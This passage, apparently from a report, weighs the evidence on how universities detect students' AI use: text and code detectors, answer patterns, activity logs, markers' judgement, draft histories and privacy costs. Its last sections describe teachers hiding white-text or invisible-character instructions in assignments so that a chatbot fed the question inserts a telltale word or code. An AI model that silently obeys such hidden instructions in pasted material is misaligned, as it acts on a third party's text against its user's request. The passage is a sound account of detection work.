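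That is good evidence for these two products, but it may not apply to students with weaker English. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write more fluently than many first-year undergraduates. The result also doesn't show how Turnitin's detector performs. CalMatters reports that Turnitin has adjusted it to avoid flagging second-language writers more often than other writers, but cites no independent test of the change.

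Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the detector. An October 2026 conference paper, which MercoPress also describes, compared 13 detectors' scores for 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. Editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. The same editing could therefore make a student look more or less suspicious, depending on which detector a department uses.

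A text's academic subject may also affect whether detectors flag it. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry. They suggest that long words and academic vocabulary raise the scores, and say to expect more flags outside science and technology. However, Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it should have flagged some of them if theological prose alone were enough to trigger a flag. A simpler explanation is that more of the recent theologians used AI, though the study can't confirm this.

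### Short, mixed and AI-edited work

Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. On product reviews of that length, GPTZero flagged 3% of human-written reviews and missed between 1% and 13% of AI-written ones, depending on the model. Pangram flagged 2% and missed at most 1.5%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages. A 3% false-positive rate might be tolerable for filtering product reviews, but in coursework it would mean six false flags among 200 honest answers.

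Detectors have even more trouble with work that mixes human and AI writing, which many students now produce. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports on a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin. The results suggest that Turnitin may overstate minor use of AI and understate heavy use in essays that are partly human-written. Such errors would hinder a teacher who wants to overlook small edits and find work that AI has done in the student's place.

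Editing with AI can make a student's own work look AI-written. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of the 2013–2015 abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither detector had flagged any of the originals. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Gemini was asked to do more than correct spelling and grammar, so the rates would probably be lower after a light proofread.

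Such a flag identifies a breach if the course bans AI editing, but is a mistake if the course allows such editing, because the student has done nothing wrong. The score can't show the marker which kind of help the student had. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* warns that AI-assisted text may make detectors less accurate, more biased or both. Detectors are therefore most useful in courses that ban AI writing and editing altogether, and of very little use in courses that allow AI to polish a draft.

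Rewriting AI text lowers detection rates, sometimes almost to zero, so a low score is weak evidence that the student wrote the work.

### Washington State University's decision

In February 2026, Washington State University ended its contract for Turnitin's AI detector but kept the similarity checker. The vice provost explained why in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). The university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. Davis calculated that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly.

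That number is slightly too high for the rate he chose, because a false-positive rate applies only to human-written work. If AI wrote 10% of the assessments, a 1% rate would produce about 1,337 false flags among the remaining 133,692. If AI wrote 30%, it would produce about 1,040. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate changes the result more. With 10% AI-written work, Turnitin's figure of 0.51% would produce about 680 false flags, and 2%, the top of the range in the memo, would produce about 2,670. The university doesn't know the real number because it never established which flags were wrong.

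The memo estimates only the false flags. In the 10% example, if the detector caught 80% of the AI-written work, it would also have correctly flagged nearly 11,900 assessments. Whether that justifies 1,337 false flags depends on how teachers respond to them, since a conversation about a draft does much less harm than a formal accusation.

Some teachers had gone straight to an accusation. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Staff were ignoring a university rule against relying on a detector alone, though this doesn't show that those students were innocent. Davis also reported growing distress and anger among students over false accusations, and noted that students couldn't see the detector's report before their teachers did.

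In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the Faculty Senate's forum, faculty members objected to losing the detector mid-semester without warning. Some had used its results as a reason to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing, which the rules allowed. They also argued that online and writing-heavy courses can't easily move to supervised work, and asked what would replace the detector. The reply acknowledged that staff generally didn't rely on the software alone, but said that false positives and student complaints still made it a problem. It offered only continued discussion in place of the detector.

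### Other universities and the case for keeping a detector

Many universities have reached the same decision. Davis lists six other US research universities that have banned Turnitin's detector in integrity cases, including UC Berkeley and Michigan State. Vanderbilt turned the detector off in August 2023, after estimating that it could have mislabelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers checked for copying the year before. Yale doesn't endorse detection software, and Cornell considers it unlikely to provide a workable solution (both quoted in Token Runner's *Detectors Out*, 2026). AFP reported in October that US universities were turning away from detectors.

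The situation is similar outside the United States. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, Mashabane (2026) asked nine South African universities about their policies. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many stressed that a detector's result isn't conclusive evidence.

Some of the official reasons are out of date. Waterloo claims in its notice that no product on the market can effectively identify AI text, and bases its doubts about reliability on studies from 2023 and 2024. The Chicago study contradicted that claim a month before Waterloo's change took effect. Waterloo's other reasons, including cost and its own tests of Turnitin, don't depend on the claim.

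Cost alone can justify cancelling an AI detector. The California State University system paid $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector in 2025, on top of what it paid for the similarity checker, according to CalMatters. That money could instead pay for examiners or for help with redesigning assignments.

The best argument for keeping a detector is that teachers will look for AI use anyway. A product with a measured false-positive rate of well under 1% may be fairer than a teacher's suspicion of an unusually fluent essay. If the university provides nothing, some teachers will probably use any free tool they find, and the four free detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno tested did badly. Outside teaching, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to one of its tracks without review in 2026 after screening them with Pangram.

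Institutions can also use a detector to estimate how common AI use is without accusing anyone. Isley and colleagues estimated that 56% of applicants to one programme in 2025 had submitted at least one essay written mostly by AI, and the programme then overhauled its admissions process. A department could scan a whole year's essays the same way and use the result to decide which assignments to supervise.

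These benefits depend on which detector a university uses and how cautiously it uses it. A reasonable policy would name one tool, keep its strictest setting, exclude short answers and courses that allow AI editing, and retest the tool on known human and AI texts whenever a major new model appears. A flag would lead only to a closer look. Turnitin would need to pass the same test, since neither its popularity nor its own figures show how it performs on a particular university's work. A university that can't follow such a policy is probably better off without a detector.

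### What happens to students' work

Using a detector means sending students' writing to an outside company. Davis warns that this could violate students' intellectual property rights and FERPA, the US law that protects education records. The risk is greatest when a teacher pastes an essay into a free website that has no contract with the university, especially if the essay contains the student's name or describes a patient.

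Outside the European Union, Turnitin's terms give it a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use submitted papers to provide and improve its services. CalMatters found that the company had 1.9 billion student papers in its database by June 2025, and that it had used student writing to develop its AI detector. Students in Virginia and Arizona sued the company over copyright in 2007 and lost, but at that time it offered only similarity checking.

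In August 2026 the University of Southampton went further than turning off AI detection and announced that it would stop using Turnitin altogether, because proposed terms would have let the company use submissions to train AI services. *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Turnitin denied using student work to train its AI writing assistant. But the company said it may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools. *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism* (Reilly, 2026) reports that Turnitin has told Queen's University in Canada that the terms won't change before 1 September 2027 and that it will give at least 30 days' notice.

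An AI-text detector does not need to keep an essay after scoring it, unlike a similarity checker, which compares new essays with old ones. A university that buys a detector can therefore insist that the company delete each essay after scoring and never use it for training.

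## Detecting AI in program code and quiz answers

AI-text detectors work best on several hundred words of prose, where a writer has many ways to make the same point. Programs and quiz answers give them much less to measure. If a first assignment asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, most correct answers go through the list, check whether each number divides by 2 and add it to a total. The rules of the programming language fix much of the rest. The code is predictable whether a student or ChatGPT wrote it, so low perplexity is weak evidence that ChatGPT did. One-sentence quiz answers have the same problem, and a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, with no prose to analyse.

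Wang and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT on computing coursework at the University of British Columbia in 2023, also ran GPTZero on 14 programs by students and ten by ChatGPT. GPTZero rated the ChatGPT programs less suspicious than the students', with scores far too low to identify them as AI. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a larger test of five detectors, which used 5,069 Python programs written by people. Those detectors couldn't reliably tell human code from ChatGPT's either.

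### Similarity checkers

Programming teachers already had similarity checkers such as MOSS and JPlag, which compare every program in a class with every other. Both first reduce each program to its structure, ignoring variable names and spacing, so a student can't hide copying by renaming variables. MOSS then turns short stretches of code into numerical fingerprints and counts how many two programs share. JPlag looks for matching sequences of basic elements, such as the start of a loop followed by an assignment.

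Code-similarity checkers such as JPlag and MOSS can detect AI-written code only if it resembles another program in the set. Wang and colleagues ran both checkers on sets of 100 submissions, in which ChatGPT had written between 5% and 50% of the programs. They counted a program as AI-written if its closest match came from ChatGPT and the similarity was above a cutoff (90% for JPlag, 70% for MOSS). Both checkers did much better when ChatGPT had written half the programs than when it had written only 5%.

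A ChatGPT program is more likely to match another when the set contains more of them. If any two ChatGPT programs for the same question have a 10% chance of being similar enough to pass the cutoff, and matches are independent, then each program in a set with five from ChatGPT has a 34% chance of matching at least one of the other four (1 − 0.9⁴). With 50 ChatGPT programs, the chance is over 99%.

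The researchers also knew which programs ChatGPT had written, but a teacher wouldn't. In a real class, two students who used ChatGPT may look as if one had copied from the other.

### Adding AI answers to the comparison

A teacher can have AI answer the assignment several times and add the programs to the set. In the example above, 20 extra ChatGPT programs would raise the chance of a match from 34% to 92% (1 − 0.9²⁴), and a match with one of them would suggest AI use rather than copying from a classmate. *Same Same But Different* (2025) recommends this method because GPT-4's programs resembled each other more than programs written by people did. However, it does not consider similarity checkers the ideal way to detect AI code.

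Bashir (2025), in *Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code*, investigated how many AI answers a teacher needs to detect AI-generated code. Fourteen ChatGPT prompts produced only five distinct groups of answers to tasks from a beginners' C course, so one answer from each group may be enough. Bashir had 43 students complete two assignments twice, once by themselves and once with AI. Students earned bonus marks if their AI version differed from the teacher's AI answers. The method was over 96% accurate, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were false flags, and the study relied on students to say honestly which version was their own.

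Students can weaken the method by asking ChatGPT for features the assignment doesn't require. When Bashir told ChatGPT to add extras such as an options menu, similarity to the teacher's set fell to 42% on average. Having ChatGPT remove the extras raised it back to 90%. This clean-up could also make students' own programs look more like AI's, so a teacher would need to check for that before using it.

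Bashir suggests giving students the AI answers along with the assignment, so that they know what will look suspicious. This may deter some of them, but it also gives everyone a complete solution to rework.

The type of task matters too. Bashir found that student and AI programs were much more alike on tasks of under 16 lines, where there are few ways to write a correct answer. On open-ended tasks, the problem is that AI's answers vary more and may not match each other. In *The Clash of Codes*, Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino (2026) found large differences between three assignments from a beginners' Python course at a Dutch university. They used JPlag to compare 1,614 submissions, some from September 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and the rest from 2024.

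| Assignment | Identical to another student's, 2022 | Identical to another student's, 2024 | Median similarity to AI answers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 48% | 52% | 64% |
| 2 | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| 3 (most open) | 0% | 1% | 51% |

Before ChatGPT existed, almost half the programs for the first assignment were identical to another student's, so a match with AI's answer is very weak evidence of AI use. On the second assignment, identical programs nearly disappeared. Students who used to copy from each other may have switched to AI, but the low similarity to AI's answers doesn't directly support this. The study compared only the 2024 programs with AI's answers. Comparing the 2022 programs too would have shown how much similarity to expect from students who couldn't have used ChatGPT.

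Staff on a C programming course at Purdue University also saw ordinary copying decline. According to *Argus*, MOSS found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment in spring 2026, far fewer than in earlier years. The staff concluded from other evidence that nearly half the class had used AI.

### What markers look for in code

Wang and colleagues asked ten instructors and teaching assistants to judge whether students or ChatGPT had written each of 32 programs, 14 of which were ChatGPT's. They were right 69% of the time and wrongly flagged 22% of the students' programs. If they did equally well on a class of 100 in which ten students had used AI, they would catch about seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 90, so nearly three-quarters of their flags would be wrong.

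Individual results varied widely. One marker classified every program correctly, and more experienced markers tended to do better. None had been trained for the task, so trained staff might do better on average. But 70% of the markers found the task very time-consuming, and all the signs they used can be misleading.

| Sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Methods the course hasn't taught | Some students have programmed before or read ahead, and AI can keep to the syllabus if a student uploads it. |
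| Coding or spelling mistakes | AI also writes faulty code, and a student can add spelling mistakes to AI's work. |
| A Scanner, Java's tool for reading input, left open | A ChatGPT program in the paper does this, but beginners forget to close it too. |
| Standard text inserted by Eclipse, a program for writing code | It shows that the student used Eclipse, but they may have pasted AI's code into the same file. |
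| Inconsistent style and spacing | Students may combine their own code with examples from lectures. |

The Purdue tool checks for signs like these automatically. It adds points for C features that the course hasn't taught and the assignment doesn't need. Staff set the weight of each feature after having AI models do old assignments, and a feature counts for less if much of the class uses it. The course server also saves students' code whenever they compile it, and the tool adds points when at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more a minute, which suggests pasting.

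Three members of staff then each spent about eight hours reviewing the students with the highest scores. They flagged 267 of 584 students (45.7%). They had enough evidence to pursue all but four of the 150 highest scorers. Those four had pasted text from the assignment sheet or had used advanced features consistently enough to suggest previous experience.

Flagged students averaged 61.9% on the supervised exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. This supports the flags overall, but many individual flags could still be wrong. The average score from the automatic checks was also close to zero in 2020 and 2022. However, staff didn't review programs from those years, so nobody knows how often the full process, which includes human judgement, would flag an innocent student. Staff could find out by reviewing anonymous programs from 2020 mixed in with the current ones.

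### Detectors trained on code

The best published results come from detectors trained for a particular course. Baek, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses*, trained language models on student programs and AI-written ones at the University of Tokyo, and the resulting detectors were over 99% accurate. On past coursework, they flagged nearly 0% of programs from 2022 and over 40% from 2024. Few students can have been using ChatGPT in 2022, so the near-zero figure suggests that the detectors produce few false positives.

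The detector also explains each verdict, which can help a marker decide where to look. But its developers trained it on explanations that GPT-4o wrote, so a convincing explanation isn't independent evidence that the verdict is right.

*Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a similar approach, using thousands of C++ programs from beginners' courses and an equal number of AI answers to the same tasks. *Argus* reports that a detector from this line of work had an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99. F1 combines missed AI work and false flags into one measure, where 1 is perfect. *Argus* also notes that the course sets the same assignments every term. A teacher who writes new assignments has no student answers to train a detector on, and one trained on last year's tasks may do worse.

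Detection is harder when the code comes from many sources. The system in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a research competition, wrongly flagged 24% of human-written programs as AI-generated. Its developers consider human review essential.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a higher rate for one programming language. One detector in *From Tokens to Files* (2026) wrongly flagged 0.55% of human-written files overall but 2.21% of those in C. The test covered 19,445 files from before 2022, enough for a fairly precise estimate, but the files came from software projects rather than students.

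*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested two specialist code detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, on 18 programming problems. Both labelled almost every program as AI. Because people had written half the programs in each comparison, both detectors were 50% accurate, the same as always answering "AI". In a real class, either one would flag nearly every honest student's work.

Djire attributes the failure to changes in the tools that generate code, but these can't explain why the detectors also misclassified the human-written programs. It seems likelier that the detectors' thresholds suited a different collection of programs. Either way, a detector that did well in its original tests may not work in a new course.

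Djire also asked eight general-purpose language models whether AI had written each program, as a teacher might by pasting a student's code into a chatbot. GPT-5-mini did best, with accuracy between 76% and 96% depending on which tool had written the AI code. Gemini 3 Flash got only 8% right in one comparison, far worse than guessing. GPT-5-mini became much worse at recognising human work when it was asked to consider the program's wording and purpose first. These results vary so much that teachers have good reason not to ask a chatbot who wrote a student's program.

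The AI-written programs in Djire's test came from tools in a collection published in 2024. No published study seems to report both how often detectors wrongly flag student programs and how often they catch code from the agents available at the end of 2026. Code that a student and an AI wrote together is even harder to classify. *Argus* cites earlier research in which small changes to AI code sharply reduced detection.

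### Answer patterns in multiple-choice tests

The pattern of answers across a whole multiple-choice test may hint at whether a student or an AI model chose them, though a single answer can't. Students tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. An AI model may miss different questions, including some that students find easy. In this invented example, two students each get five out of eight.

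| Question, from easiest to hardest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Student B | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

One measure of how unusual a pattern is, *G*, counts the pairs of questions in which a student missed the easier one but got the harder one right. Student A has two such pairs, because they missed question 4 but got 5 and 6 right. Student B has 12. The maximum for a student with *r* correct answers out of *J* questions is *r*(*J* − *r*), which is 15 here. Dividing *G* by this maximum gives 0.13 for Student A and 0.8 for Student B.

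In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) tested *G* and three related measures on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took both tests 20 times. When AI made up 5% of the test-takers, its answer patterns were clearly more irregular than the students' on all four measures. But this difference between groups doesn't show how many students a threshold would wrongly flag.

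The method also needs at least about 20 questions, and it works less well as more students use AI. When AI use reached 25%, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant. The class's own answers determine which questions count as hard, so if many students use AI, the questions it answers well start to look easy. If the questions haven't changed, a teacher could instead use an earlier supervised class's answers to determine how hard each one is.

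In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, Ben Sorenson and Kenneth Hanson of Florida State University estimated the error rate of their detection method. With the threshold set to catch every ChatGPT attempt, the false-positive rate was below 10% on most of their 20 exams. In a class of 200 where ten students used ChatGPT, a 10% rate would mean flagging those ten and 19 honest students.

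Inside Higher Ed described the method as nearly 100% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of several per cent. Hanson told the publication that it probably isn't worth an individual professor's effort, partly because staff have to run the answers through the program six times. The study also used ChatGPT 3.5, which made many more mistakes than current models.

Newer models still have some odd weaknesses. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the three older models in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. On one chemistry question, 92% of students answered correctly, compared with only 48% of chatbot attempts. On another, the figures were 43% and 92%. These results pool the old and new models, whose overall scores formed two distinct groups, so they don't show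 how irregular the newest models' answers are.

Better models will make the method less useful, because a perfect score contains no unusual pairs. Near-perfect scores are also a problem, because one careless slip can produce the most extreme result possible. A student who misses only the easiest of 22 questions has all 21 possible unusual pairs.

Students can have uneven results for other innocent reasons, such as missing an early lecture, misreading a question or guessing well. Strugatski and Alexandron mention learning disabilities as another possible cause. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* warns that methods based on group patterns can treat a characteristic associated with cheating as if it were cheating. It cites a survey in which students who spoke a language other than English at home were more likely to report contract cheating.

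### Response times and activity logs

Online quizzes usually record how long students spend on each question. A correct answer after ten seconds is suspicious if the question comes with a 400-word passage, and so is spending almost the same time on every question, easy or hard. But the student may have read the passage earlier, guessed, or worked out several answers on paper before entering them. A student using AI may also work at an ordinary pace. The agent in Silent Student's advertisement averaged about 27 seconds a question, which a well-prepared student could easily match on a short quiz.

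Timing is more informative about a whole class than about one student. Rismanchian and colleagues found that the time students spent on word problems in unsupervised placement tests fell by 11.6%. A teacher with logs from supervised and unsupervised quizzes could look for a similar gap, but the average wouldn't show which students had used AI.

Some quiz software also records what students do on the page. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) used logs from 52 students who had 90 seconds for each question. It grouped the students by how often they selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page, because students do these things when they use popular cheating extensions. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) used similar signs to label 23 of 52 programming students as high-risk,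 even though they took the exam in a supervised room.

Akçapınar then tried to predict those labels from students' activity on the course site in the first eight weeks, and was right for 73.1% of them. Calling every student low-risk would have been right for 55.8%. More importantly, the labels are not confirmed cases of cheating, so even a perfect prediction would show only which students later clicked in suspicious ways. Some students select text to keep their place as they read, and a notification can take focus from the exam page. A student who reads the questions to ChatGPT on a phone leaves none of these traces.

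## Markers' judgement, draft histories and hidden instructions

Even with a detector's score or an odd activity log, someone has to read the essay. Markers can also gather their own evidence by judging the prose, asking how the work developed from draft to draft, or hiding an instruction in the question whose effect will show up in an answer pasted from a chatbot.

### Markers who weren't asked to look

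In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly tested whether staff would notice AI answers during ordinary marking (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They used accounts for 33 invented students to submit 63 GPT-4 answers to five take-home psychology exams, without editing the wording. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts.

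Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%) for suspected misconduct of any kind, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. All four were sets of short answers, and markers flagged none of the 17 essays. With so few scripts, the true flagging rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. The test gives no false-positive rate, because nobody knows which of the real students had used AI.

Nearly all the staff knew that AI threatened their exams, and the department had told them to look for answers that seemed too good for a timed exam, material the module hadn't taught, and references that didn't support the claims. The test measured what markers reported, which may be less than they suspected. A marker with many scripts to get through and a vague doubt about one of them may prefer to give it a mark and move on.

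### Readers who use ChatGPT every day

People can detect AI writing far better when they are paid to look for it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from publications such as the *New York Times* and had AI models write 150 more with the same headlines. Readers judged the articles in batches of 60, half of each batch AI-written, and explained each verdict in a paragraph.

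Four readers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, did little better than guessing on the first batch. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used AI for writing or editing, caught 93% of the AI articles in that batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

The five frequent users then judged the other four batches, some of which contained AI text that the researchers had reworded to make it harder to recognise. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which was written by AI. Individually they were less reliable, with detection rates from 59% to 97% and false-positive rates from 1% to 12% over the whole test. One reader caught most of the early AI articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, because their contractions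 and slang seemed human.

This is good evidence that some people can recognise AI prose, but not that every heavy ChatGPT user can. The researchers recruited four of the five after one reader with a similar background had done almost perfectly. Also, professional journalists wrote the human articles, and their work may be easier to distinguish from AI prose than student essays are.

### Why the results differ

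The Reading markers had other work to do and no reason to expect an AI script in any particular place, whereas Russell's readers knew what they were looking for and had several minutes for each text. Expectation alone can make a large difference. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) describes a small experiment in which people who knew their chat partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who hadn't been told.

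Still, most people can't reliably identify AI text even when asked to. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, and in 17 of them the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. In the study closest to university marking, 63 lecturers judged excerpts that resembled German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts but wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones. In a class of 100 where ten students had used AI, lecturers with those rates would catch about six of the ten and suspect about 32 of the other 90. Sixty trainee teachers did no better on school essays, with an average accuracy of 49.9%.

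The review somewhat understates how well skilled individuals can recognise AI-written text, because it calculates uncertainty from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. With two readers, even a perfect score gives a range from 34% to 100%, so the review can't count it as better than chance. Yet two people who rated applications to a physiotherapy programme recognised AI-written statements 97% and 99% of the time.

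More recent work also finds large differences between people in the same job. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 application essays from 2023 and 2024, half of which the researchers had classed as AI-written. Most could tell the two groups apart, though imperfectly, but one rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human".

Training has helped less than experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy at recognising GPT-3's text to only about 55%. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well markers recognise coursework written by the models available at the end of 2026.

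A department can run its own test by mixing recent AI answers with student essays from before ChatGPT and asking each marker to sort them. The test needs a lot of old essays, because a marker who sees 20 of them and wrongly flags none could still have a false-positive rate of 14%.

### Signs that deserve a closer look

A sign of AI writing is useful if it is much more common in AI work than in honest work. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI wrote 10% of the essays in a class, so the odds that any one essay is AI-written are 1 to 9. If the word "crucial" appears in 60% of AI essays and 30% of human ones, finding it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If 10% of AI essays cite a source that doesn't exist, but only 0.5% of human essays do, finding such a citation multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability from 10% to 69%. A rare and specific fault can therefore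 be stronger evidence than a common habit of style.

Another advantage of invented sources as evidence is that anyone can check them, by looking for the article in the journal and the quotation on the page. Honest students also garble references or copy them from unreliable websites, so it helps to rule out a wrong year or a misspelt name first. A source that doesn't exist is a fault in the work whoever wrote it, so the marker can deduct marks for it without deciding whether the student used AI.

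A claim that isn't in the set text doesn't prove that a student used AI. If an essay on a novel discusses a scene that occurs only in the film, the student probably didn't rely on the book, but the scene may have come from AI, a study guide or the film itself.

A sudden change from a student's earlier work is harder to interpret. It is most informative when the earlier work was supervised and of the same kind, for example when both pieces are short analyses of a poem. But students also improve, get help from a tutor, or write better about a subject they like. If AI wrote the earlier coursework too, the new work may not look different.

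Polished prose is a poor sign of AI use, because students are supposed to polish their work. The less experienced readers in Russell's study often flagged neutral prose and unusual words as AI-written, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI.

AI models' favourite words did help the frequent users, who mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. But they also mentioned it in 31% of their explanations when they wrongly flagged human work, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". The models' habits also differ. In the first batches, 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone called Emily or Sarah, while o1-pro tended to use the names of real people.

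The frequent users took dashes as a sign of a human writer, but many people now treat a long dash as a sign of ChatGPT. A student's use or avoidance of dashes is not a good reason for suspicion.

### Version histories and replays

A marker who doubts that a student wrote an essay can ask to see its version history. Google Docs and the online version of Word save earlier versions of a document with dates and times. These can show an outline growing into paragraphs over two weeks, or 1,500 words appearing all at once.

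Honest work can look like either. A student may draft in another program, on a phone or on paper, then move the finished text into the document. Dictation produces text in bursts. Some students think for days and write everything the night before the deadline. A missing history means very little unless the teacher told students at the start to keep one and which program to use.

Writing-replay tools let a marker see how a document was written. Draftback, a browser extension, plays back the edits to a Google document, while Grammarly's Authorship feature sorts text into categories such as typed and pasted. A replay shows where a pasted passage went and whether the student reworked it. The passage may be a quotation, the student's own notes or a paragraph moved from another file, so the marker still has to ask the student where it came from.

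Spending five minutes on each student's draft history would take ten hours for a class of 120, but one hour if markers checked only 12 essays that had an invented source or another specific problem. Histories can also reveal details unrelated to the assessment, such as when a student sleeps, what a friend wrote in the comments, or a personal paragraph the student deleted. Asking the student to open the document and show the relevant parts is less intrusive than having the university collect every file.

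### Typing logs

A typing log records each key press and its timing. It can be informative because people composing a text tend to pause before a new sentence or idea, and go back to change what they have written. Researchers are increasingly trying to verify authorship from such patterns, as in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026).

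Typing also varies for reasons unrelated to AI. A student who has a tremor, is using a new keyboard or is writing in a second language may pause in unusual places, and one who plans carefully on paper first may type almost without stopping. A log taken during a half-hour test is much easier to interpret than one covering three weeks of work on two computers.

Logs are the most intrusive of these records. They can include everything the student typed and deleted, and typing rhythm can help identify a person. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used for identification, so a university needs a clear legal basis before it uses typing rhythm to identify students. Software can summarise a log in seconds, but a marker who doesn't understand the summary can't judge whether it is right.

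All these records can be fabricated, as *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) argues for typing logs. A convincing history therefore lends some support to a student's account but does not prove it.

### Research notes and staged drafts

Research notes record what a student read and what they made of it. Good ones contain page numbers, half-formed questions and ideas the student later dropped. The marker can ask about specific details in them, such as why the student abandoned a source. But many honest students keep only open browser tabs or scribbles in a book's margins, and AI can produce tidy notes on request.

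Staged drafts show how the work changed between an outline, a first draft and the final version. Big changes may reflect good feedback, and very small ones may mean the student writes carefully the first time. The drafts are most useful as evidence when students write one in class, which gives the marker a supervised sample on the same topic. Drafts also help students start early and use advice, so they may be worth requiring even if they never expose AI use.

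Spending ten minutes reading and commenting on each draft adds 20 hours per stage for a class of 120 students. Notes take less time if the teacher reads them only when a question comes up. Drafts and notes are both less intrusive than typing logs, provided students can leave out private material.

No one seems to have published detection and false-positive rates for version histories, replays, notes or drafts on ordinary coursework of known authorship. A teacher can still use these records to start a conversation about the work, but can't say how often they would mislead.

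### Instructions hidden in the question

Some teachers plant a sign of chatbot use in students' answers instead of looking for one. In summer 2026, the historian Jason Gibson of Alcorn State University in Mississippi asked two classes to compare the Industrial Revolution with the digital age. In white text, he added an instruction to include the word "Madagascar". Students couldn't see the instruction on a white page, but anyone who copied the question into a chatbot copied it too. Gibson told the *New York Sun* that he was tired of reading AI responses (Funk, 2026, *History Professor Sneaks Hidden Text Into Assignment*).

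AfroTech reports that the word appeared in 32 of 35 answers, and that those students failed part of their midterm. One of them had written that Madagascar "flowed sideways through the afternoon". Gibson invited appeals and received two. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he corrected one student's mark because of an issue with dark mode.

The false-positive rate is the share of honest students who are wrongly flagged, not the share of flags that are later corrected, which was one in 32 here. If the other 31 flags were right and the three students without the word hadn't used AI, then four students were honest and the method wrongly flagged one of them. Four students are far too few for a reliable rate, but the example shows that we can learn little about the risk to honest students from a high number of flags.

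Mein-MMO's *Students secretly rely on AI, but a professor has had enough* describes a similar "Trojan horse" used by Will Teague, a historian at Angelo State University in Texas. By his own account, it exposed 33 of 122 papers. He then gave the class a chance to come forward, and another 14 students admitted using AI. The trick therefore caught at most 70% of the AI users (33 of 47), and a smaller share if others stayed silent. Teague set the students a reading on AI and a reflection instead of punishing them, and he hid another instruction in the reflection task. Thirty-six students completed the reflection, and only one used AI.

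The chatbot's replies sometimes revealed Teague's hidden instructions. Students were asked whether to include Marxism, which was part of the trap, and they said yes. Hidden instructions mainly catch students who don't read the conversation or the answer carefully. Someone who has AI write the whole essay but reads it before submitting will probably notice the mention of Madagascar.

### Whether current models notice

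Invisible characters are a more elaborate version of white text. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) presents a free tool that writes an instruction in characters that screens don't display. A chatbot that follows the instruction will remind the student to work honestly and end its reply with a code the teacher can search for.

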